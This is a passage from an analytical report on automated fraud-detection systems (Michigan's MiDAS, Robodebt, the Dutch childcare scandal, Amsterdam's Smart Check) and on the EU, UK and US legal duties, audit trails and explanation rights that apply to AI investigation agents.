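| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
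| Software, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings. The findings, together with another 4,955 cases that had gone to appeal, concerned 49,910 people. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The higher 93% error rate in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) came from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

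According to the agency, most of the people it cleared had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The 85% is therefore the share of fraud accusations that the agency could not sustain, which is higher than the share of people who owed nothing.

### What Michigan's investigators could change

The lower reversal rate for cases that went to an investigator is weak evidence that human review prevented about half of the errors, because cases were not assigned to investigators at random and the ones they received may have been stronger to begin with. Staff who made fraud findings also used the same decision rules as the software, so an investigator who followed those rules correctly would still find fraud whenever a claimant had failed to reply.

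It is unclear how often a person took part. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the system's log showed "batch", the label for an automatic step, beside each stage of the decision. The stages followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency explained the first 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven, averaging over all 13 weeks made it look as if they had earned $500 in every week of the claim. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied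 weekly figures, so some of the people it cleared may have worked while claiming.

Even excluding the cases it reversed because of averaging, the agency reversed about 20% of the rest, so averaging was not the only problem. In 15% of all reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new, which an investigator could have tried to do before making the accusation.

The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that the software only propose decisions and that an examiner review them. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with the software, which would have encouraged automation bias. CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh. That hesitation was probably one of the agency's better safeguards, given the reversal rates.

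Claimants' appeals and lawsuits, news reports and state audits exposed the problem. In February 2016 the state auditor reported that only 8% of appealed fraud findings had been upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). This was an obvious reason to check the findings that no one had appealed, although it didn't prove that 92% of all findings were wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A second audit that April, covered in FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

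Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, affecting about 40,000 workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The state settled that case for $20 million a few months later. In the separate federal lawsuit, a 2023 appeal ruling (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*) gave two agency supervisors immunity without deciding whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. The agency awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, Bridge Michigan reported. Staff were still designing the new system in December 2023, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023).

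### Australia: an averaging rule applied to hundreds of thousands

Robodebt made much the same mistake over a whole year. Australia's Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The software compared the annual income in people's tax records with the income they had reported each fortnight. If a person did not explain a difference, the software divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

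Income averaging makes sense only for people with steady earnings. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, an expert who advised the Royal Commission pointed out that many benefit recipients do not work standard full-time hours, and that averaging affects students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A student who worked all summer and claimed benefits during term would appear to have earned money throughout the term.

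Human review had little chance of correcting this because the department had shifted the checking to recipients. Instead of obtaining payslips from employers, it relied on recipients to produce them, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how some people could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The department was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the markers identifying them in its files often lapsed. Private debt collectors had incentives to mention the government's enforcement powers.

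An Australian Senate inquiry estimated in *Accountability and justice* that Robodebt had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, or roughly A$2,000 each. Robodebt demanded repayment of debts and did not formally find people guilty of fraud, but the Royal Commission concluded that it "made many people feel like criminals".

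Australia's Robodebt scheme has no error rate to compare with Michigan's. The Australian government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaged income, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Some of the people issued these debts may have owed money, but an averaged income could not establish that.

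The fault was publicly known long before the scheme ended. Robodebt faced heavy criticism by the end of 2016, and tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. But each tribunal decision settled only one person's debt, and the department kept applying the rule to everyone else until November 2019. The Royal Commission's 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Albanese quoted as prime minister in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

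### The Netherlands: a risk score without reasons

The Dutch tax authority, which pays parents a benefit towards childcare costs, used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but was not told why they had scored high. The official could check an application for problems, but could not tell whether its score was high because of a missing invoice or because of the parent's nationality.

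A strict reading of the law made the consequences much worse. If parents could not show that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, officials could demand the entire benefit for the year, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Even a reviewer who had every document and applied the rule correctly could therefore ruin a family over a small shortfall.

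The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The model's score did not select all of these parents, because officials also investigated whole childcare agencies along with the parents who used them. The total therefore can't be used to calculate how often the model was wrong.

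The affair became a national scandal in 2019, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. A wider parliamentary inquiry reported in February 2024 that all three branches of the state had been "blind" to people and the law, according to a document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. In a speech on receiving the report, the speaker said that nobody had acted on the warning signs and that parents who fought the system had practically no chance from the start (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The state now pays at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim.

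### Amsterdam: testing for fairness before full use

Amsterdam knew this history when it began developing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, in 2019. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, and treat groups more equally than its caseworkers had.

The system used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each input adds to the score. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. An application with a score above 0.56 went to an employee who checked whether it merited investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated and a third made the final decision, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. Staff also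 received training and written instructions on automation bias.

The city first ran the model on past applications, and experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is an independent analysis for which the city ran tests on its own data. It compares the errors in four ways. These are the results for the original model.

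| Measure | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on people without Dutch citizenship by the first three measures and harder on Dutch citizens by the last. The measures can disagree because the city's investigators considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating, against 47% of the Dutch ones. If that difference is real, no adjustment can make a model with imperfect predictions treat both groups equally on every measure. If it reflects investigators' prejudice, a model trained on their decisions will repeat that prejudice.

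The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. In the training data, it gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the rest. This removed most of the gap by nationality. But the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and that difference grew.

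The city had also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, while the original model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and men more often.

### Why Amsterdam stopped

The city then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It wrongly flagged women at a rate 22% higher than men.

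A gap of that size could be due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 80 men and 98 women. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. So the pilot was too small to show whether the model was fair to women.

Accounts also differ on how well the model performed. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the final evaluation found better performance and fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports writes that the pilot had no comparison group because the model replaced the caseworkers' selection, but the Pulitzer Center describes people reviewing the same applications alongside the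 model. Because it is unclear whether the pilot had a comparison group, neither claim about performance is secure.

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for flagging people was too low, which would have been easy to fix. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would not necessarily have made the errors more equal.

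Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, objected that the city had returned to caseworkers who were also biased. His objection is strong because the city knew about this bias and, as of June 2025, had repeatedly postponed a promised report on it.

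Critics thought the project should never have reached a pilot. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their representatives had advised the city to stop, arguing that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, warned that balancing errors between two large groups could leave smaller ones, such as migrant women, worse off. He also questioned whether past behaviour should be used to judge people at all. More testing could resolve the objections from Berkers and de Koning, but not this question.

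Amsterdam's decision to stop was reasonable because the city could not keep its promise to show that the model did not discriminate. An employee could see from the model's explanations which inputs had raised an applicant's score, and those inputs might all look sensible. The unequal treatment became visible only when the city compared hundreds of applicants.

### What this means for investigation agents

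Human oversight failed in different ways in these systems, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Failure | Where it occurred | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed the finding | MiDAS's automatic decisions | A person approves each accusation before it takes effect |
| The reviewer could not see the reasons | The Dutch risk score | The reviewer sees the inputs and the records behind them |
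| The accused had to disprove the accusation | MiDAS's questionnaires, Robodebt's demands for payslips | The organisation needs evidence of its own, and silence does not count |
| The rule itself was wrong | Wage averaging in Michigan and Australia, all-or-nothing repayment in the Netherlands | Someone has the power to suspend the rule for everyone |

Unlike these systems, an investigation agent can read a claimant's written explanation, notice that the post office returned a letter, and draft a request for weekly wage records. It can also give a reviewer its reasons, with links to the evidence. The 85% reversal rate in Michigan is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent would be wrong.

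However, an agent that follows a bad rule can make the result look better supported than MiDAS ever did. In the Michigan example, it might write:

> The claimant earned $500 in each of the seven weeks for which she claimed benefits, and reported none of it.

A link would lead to the employer's report, which would show $6,500 for the quarter. The arithmetic would be right, and a reviewer who opened the record would probably approve the finding. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to notice that the employer never reported weekly wages. The agent should therefore label the $500 as an estimate that assumes equal pay every week. It should not propose a verdict of fraud until it has actual weekly figures.

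An agent may treat a claimant's silence as evidence of guilt, much as the security agents tested by Tsegai and colleagues tended to dismiss an alert when their searches found nothing. The case file should therefore show when the organisation sent each letter, to which address, and whether it came back. Mendyk's file contained several returned letters, which should have prompted someone to find her new address.

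Reviewers also need a way to challenge the rule behind a verdict, not only the verdict itself. Michigan's 72% figure is known only because the agency recorded why it had reversed each finding. An organisation that counted reversals by reason from the start could suspend a rule after the first few dozen reversals for the same reason, and reopen the earlier cases. The count should also draw on appeals, although people who never received the accusation, or could not cope with it, will be missing from them.

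Reopening earlier cases is likely to be harder with an agent than with a fixed formula. Everyone harmed by a formula has something in common that software can search for, such as an averaged wage. An agent may misread one person's payslip and overlook another's letter, and a change of model can introduce new mistakes. To find the people affected, the organisation has to know which version of the agent handled each case, which instructions it had and which records it read.

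## Legal duties, records and the accused person's right to an answer

The law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States generally allows organisations to use AI agents in fraud investigations. The rules mostly concern whether a person really made the decision that follows, what the organisation can prove about that decision later, and what it must tell the person it accused. A benefit claimant and a bank customer can have very different rights even when the evidence against them is equally weak.

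### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Withdrawing a benefit or closing a bank account would normally qualify. An organisation can automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes a law could authorise. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

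In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for organisations to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve every result. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the lender to refuse the loan.

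The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain it, because the lender did not know how the credit agency calculated the score and the agency could say it had not made the decision.

The same reasoning could apply to a supplier that runs an investigation agent for a bank, if the bank nearly always accepts the agent's verdicts. The Court did not say what rate of acceptance is too high, and a high rate alone does not show that the reviews are careless. If the bank runs the agent itself, the question is whether its employee took a real part in the decision.

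Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the changes to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed that text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The package was still a proposal in June 2026, when the Council issued its negotiating mandate (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

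### What makes human involvement meaningful

Under 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so a token approval does not count as human oversight. An employee who sees only the agent's summary probably does not meet this standard, however senior they are.

Dutch courts applied the test to accusations of fraud in a case against Uber. The company had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them, and told the courts that employees in a risk team had reviewed the cases. A district court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, because Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. Uber had not established what the employees were qualified to judge, and the drivers had had no chance to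 give their side. An organisation therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did, beyond a policy requiring review.

The UK has written the idea into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on this came into force in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. (Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example their reliability or financial situation.)

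But the Act also made automated decisions much easier to justify. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person and allow them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A UK bank could therefore let an agent close an account and have an employee review the case only if the customer objects. This protects customers who receive the bank's letter, understand it and have time to reply. Others can go unprotected, as happened at Michigan's unemployment agency.

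For money laundering, the EU has chosen the opposite approach. Its Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, covers banks and other businesses that must check their customers. Article 76 allows them to use automated systems, including AI, but requires meaningful human intervention in any decision to accept, refuse or drop a customer, refuse a one-off transaction, or change how closely they check someone. The system may use only data obtained through the business's customer checks, which could restrict an agent that searches the open web. The list does not include a temporary hold on an existing customer's payment, where a delay of hours can lose the money.

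### Which agents the AI Act covers

The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

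An investigation agent will usually count as high-risk if a benefits agency uses it, but usually not if a bank does. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. This would probably have covered the Dutch childcare model. The list also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud.

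The Commission published draft guidelines on the list in May 2026. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the guidelines interpret the fraud exception narrowly, so fraud detection must be the system's main purpose and checks for money laundering do not qualify. Systems that run those checks do not usually need the exception, because they do not usually assess creditworthiness and so are not on the list. Another law firm, William Fry, notes that the list has no fraud exception for systems that assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance. An agent that investigates insurance claims does neither, so that entry probably does not cover it.

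The Act exempts systems that perform a preparatory task and do not materially influence the decision, but never systems that profile people. An agent that weighs a claimant's records to judge their honesty almost certainly profiles them, even if a benefits agency argues that it only prepares cases for an employee. Splitting the agent into separate tools for searching, summarising and scoring may not help. In the draft guidelines' discussion of recruitment software, the assessment depends on whether the combined system shapes the outcome, even if each part seems minor. A tool that only sorts incoming letters by type would have a better claim to the exemption. The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes.

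Law enforcement has separate rules. Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that rely solely on a profile or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a week before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses discussed here. Systems already in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agency that introduced an agent in November 2027 could operate it for more than two and a half years without meeting the requirements, provided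 it did not change the design significantly. Few agents stay unchanged for that long, and replacing the language model could well count as a significant change, though this is not settled.

### Federal agencies and banks in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It treats an AI system as high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees the system. Agencies must test high-impact systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and ensure human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also offer the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal.

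The IRS says an employee will make every decision in its pilot. But if the employee works mainly from the file the agent built, that file is arguably a principal basis for the decision. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, so a taxpayer challenging a decision still has to use the tax appeal system or the courts.

In 2011, US bank supervisors published guidance on model risk that asked banks to have each model tested by independent, knowledgeable people with enough influence to get it changed. In April 2026, the supervisors replaced it with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. The new guidance therefore covers a bank's fraud-scoring model but not the agent that investigates the resulting alerts. The bank is still responsible for the agent under its general duty to operate safely and legally, and it would be sensible to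 test the agent at least as thoroughly as the scoring model.

### What auditors found at the IRS

An agency cannot apply these rules to a tool if its oversight officials do not know the tool exists. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) explains why the IRS inventory left out the contracted tools that the agency's Criminal Investigation unit uses to gather information online and help build criminal cases.

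IRS policy required staff to report all AI but did not explicitly mention contracted tools or law enforcement. Officials responsible for tools missing from the inventory told GAO they knew about the oversight process but not that it applied to them. Criminal Investigation officials also thought an inventory entry might reveal sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested putting a brief entry in the main inventory and the details in a restricted one. Criminal Investigation planned to submit seven more AI uses. A new IRS policy from February 2026 covers contracted and sensitive tools.

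Nobody had checked the IRS's existing contracts for AI. Officials had not realised that ID.me, which verifies taxpayers' identities for the IRS, was using AI. The IRS already had software that could search the full text of its contracts, but its procurement officials had no plans to use it for this.

GAO also found at least one problem in each of 62 existing entries, and more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. One entry covered two uses of the same tool. Staff had developed it to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units now used it to select returns for enforcement. Errors in the enforcement use affect different taxpayers and have more serious consequences, so GAO wanted separate entries. IRS officials disagreed because the uses had a similar goal. The IRS had also suspended its quality reviews of the inventory in early 2025, after losing staff.

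In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, who audits the IRS from within the Treasury Department, reported on whether the agency could show that it had tested its high-impact AI. According to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026), one of five cases had documents setting out the testing procedures and the other four had no testing documentation. IRS managers said that staff had checked the data but had not made it a priority to document the checks. The managers may be right, and five cases are a small sample, but without documents an outsider cannot tell whether the checks were done.

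The IRS agreed with the recommendations and promised that by November 2026 it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems it was already using. OMB had given agencies until April 2026 to put its minimum practices in place.

### What the audit trail must hold

An audit trail should let someone who had no part in a case reconstruct it without asking the people who did. No single law lists everything an investigation agent's audit trail needs for this, so the list below is based on the mistakes that agents and reviewers make.

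| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Original documents as they arrived, with dates | Whether the agent's summary left something out |
| The text that software extracted from them, and files that failed to open | Whether the agent could read each document |
| The alert, the score and the version of the rule or model that produced them | Why the organisation opened the case |
| The agent's model version, instructions, settings and list of accessible databases | Which other cases the same fault may have affected |
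| Every tool call, with its time, request, result and any error | Whether a search found nothing or failed |
| Every draft and proposed verdict, with the investigator's edits | When a claim entered the file, and who added it |
| What the reviewer's screen showed and which records they opened | Whether the reviewer could have seen the evidence |
| The reviewer's first view, final decision and reasons | Who answers for the decision, and on what grounds |
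| Letters to the accused, with addresses and returned post, and any replies or appeals | Whether the person had a chance to answer |

As with AIDA's ledger, ordinary software should write these entries as the events happen, and nobody should be able to edit them afterwards. In the lawsuit over Michigan's MiDAS system, the log gave reason to doubt a witness's account of who had made the findings.

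The organisation has to save the model's outputs, because the instructions and the model version are not enough to recreate what happened. A language model can give different answers to the same request, the databases it searched will have changed, and suppliers eventually withdraw old models. The organisation should also save the model's written reasoning where the supplier makes it available. Auditors can use this reasoning to find leads, but it should not be treated as the official explanation.

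The original documents are the easiest records to lose because the case file looks complete without them. *Contestability* notes that the public account of the IRS pilot does not say whether the agency will keep the summary, its source material and the version of the tool. If a summary reduces a taxpayer's three documents to a phrase, someone can discover this later only by comparing the summary with the originals.

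Organisations should keep an agent's logs for at least as long as the decision can be challenged or enforced. The AI Act will require them to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Fraud disputes can take much longer. Michigan's review in 2017 covered findings from 2013, and Robodebt pursued supposed overpayments from 2010. An organisation that deletes the logs after six months may still hold the accusation but be unable to show how it arose. US banks must keep suspicious activity reports and their supporting documents for five years.

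A full audit trail also raises privacy concerns, because it holds the bank statements and letters of many people who did nothing wrong and records what employees do minute by minute. The organisation should restrict who can search the trail, log those searches, and tell reviewers what the trail records about them. It can test the trail by asking a colleague who never worked on an old case to work out from the records what the reviewer knew.

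### Explanations for different readers

The investigator, the auditor, the court and the accused need different information, and one document can't serve all of them. The investigator has to decide a single case, using the case file and its source links.

To judge whether the whole process works, an auditor needs error rates, reasons for reversals, comparisons between groups of people and a history of changes to the agent. Individual complaints cannot replace this evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026), a proposal about AI in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, points out that algorithmic harm often shows up only as a statistical pattern that no single patient could detect or prove.

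A court needs the original records, proof that nobody has altered them, and a witness who can say what they checked and why they reached their conclusion. The agent's rationale may help lawyers find the evidence, but an investigator who can only repeat it will struggle under cross-examination. The court may also need to examine the software. In a 2022 ruling on the screening of airline passengers (C-817/19), the Court of Justice held that a court reviewing a decision based on the screening must be able to see all the grounds and evidence for it, including the screening criteria and how the programs applied them. The passenger must be able to see them too, except where state security is at risk.

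The accused person needs to know what the organisation believes they did, which facts it relied on, which of their documents it received, and how to answer. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far a change in her data would have altered the result, could be enough. An organisation that gives a counterfactual explanation should produce it by rerunning the case with the changed data, not by asking the language model.

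This right is tied to automated decisions, so the accused person's claim to an explanation weakens as an employee reviews the case more seriously. The AI Act partly closes this gap. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, which can include decisions that a person made. One argument published by AlgoSoc is that Article 86 may have limited impact because the GDPR already provides a similar right. That seems right for fully automated decisions, but Article 86 may be more useful than the GDPR when people review the agent's verdicts.

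It is not clear that anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The postponement does not mention the chapter containing Article 86, so the right appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those do not apply until December 2027. It will also do little for most bank customers, since their bank's agent usually won't be high-risk. They will have to wait until July 2027, when the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will entitle them to an explanation of decisions that result from automated or AI processes and let them challenge those decisions.

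A good explanation can be short. Suppose the supplier of the four invoices in Vasudevan's example is a self-employed builder, whom the GDPR protects as it would not protect a company. The customer could write:

> We have suspended payment of your invoices for $9,800, $9,750, $9,900 and $9,850. They do not show where you did the work, and we have found no purchase orders for them. We have not concluded that you did anything wrong. Please tell us within 30 days who ordered the work, where you did it, and whether it was one job or several. Quotations, emails or photographs would help. We used AI software to collect the records. An employee who can release the payment will read your reply and everything you attach.

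The builder can answer every point without knowing anything about AI. The last sentence has to be true, because a right to reply is worth little if the agent summarizes the reply in one line and nobody opens the attachments. If the builder doesn't answer, the customer should try to contact them another way.

### When the organisation may not explain

US law forbids a bank to reveal a suspicious activity report or any information that would show that one exists. The EU and the UK have similar "tipping-off" bans, because a launderer who learns of a report can move the money or destroy evidence. The new EU right to an explanation therefore does not extend to reports of suspicion. If a bank closes a customer's account after such a report, the customer may never learn why and so may be unable to correct a mistake.

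US rules keep a suspicious activity report secret, but not the underlying transactions and documents. US courts have likewise protected drafts of a report but not ordinary business records. An agent that puts its searches, findings and draft report in a single log can mix protected material with unprotected material. If the bank keeps anything that mentions a report in a separate file from the start, it can later give a court the transaction records and search results without revealing whether it filed a report.

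Organisations also withhold reasons because detailed ones could help fraudsters avoid detection. The Dutch government made this argument when it refused to disclose the risk model for SyRI, a system that combined data from several public bodies to find possible benefit and tax fraud. The District Court of The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.

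The argument for secrecy is strong for thresholds and weights. A supplier who learns that invoices under $10,000 need no human approval can keep false invoices below that amount. The argument is much weaker for the facts of a person's own case, most of which they already know. The letter to the builder leaves out the approval limit but includes a question about how many jobs there were, and the answer may decide the case. Some facts fall in between. If an agency tells a forger that the tax number on a payslip was wrong, the forger can correct it on the next one. The agency could instead say that it was unable to verify the payslip and ask for permission to contact the employer directly, which an honest claimant can easily grant.

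Where an organisation has good reason to withhold information, an independent body can review it instead. In the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases. The same arrangement would suit fraud thresholds. It works less well for a secret report, because someone who doesn't know the report exists has no reason to ask an authority to examine it.

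For those cases, the authority would have to act without a complaint. It could regularly examine a random sample of the accounts that banks closed after an agent's investigation, with access to the full audit trail and the power to order a bank to reopen an account. Time limits on secrecy would also help, because many reasons for it disappear once an investigation ends. The law could then require the organisation to disclose whatever no longer needs protection. Until that disclosure, the employee who reviews the agent's file may be the only person able to notice that the customer is innocent.
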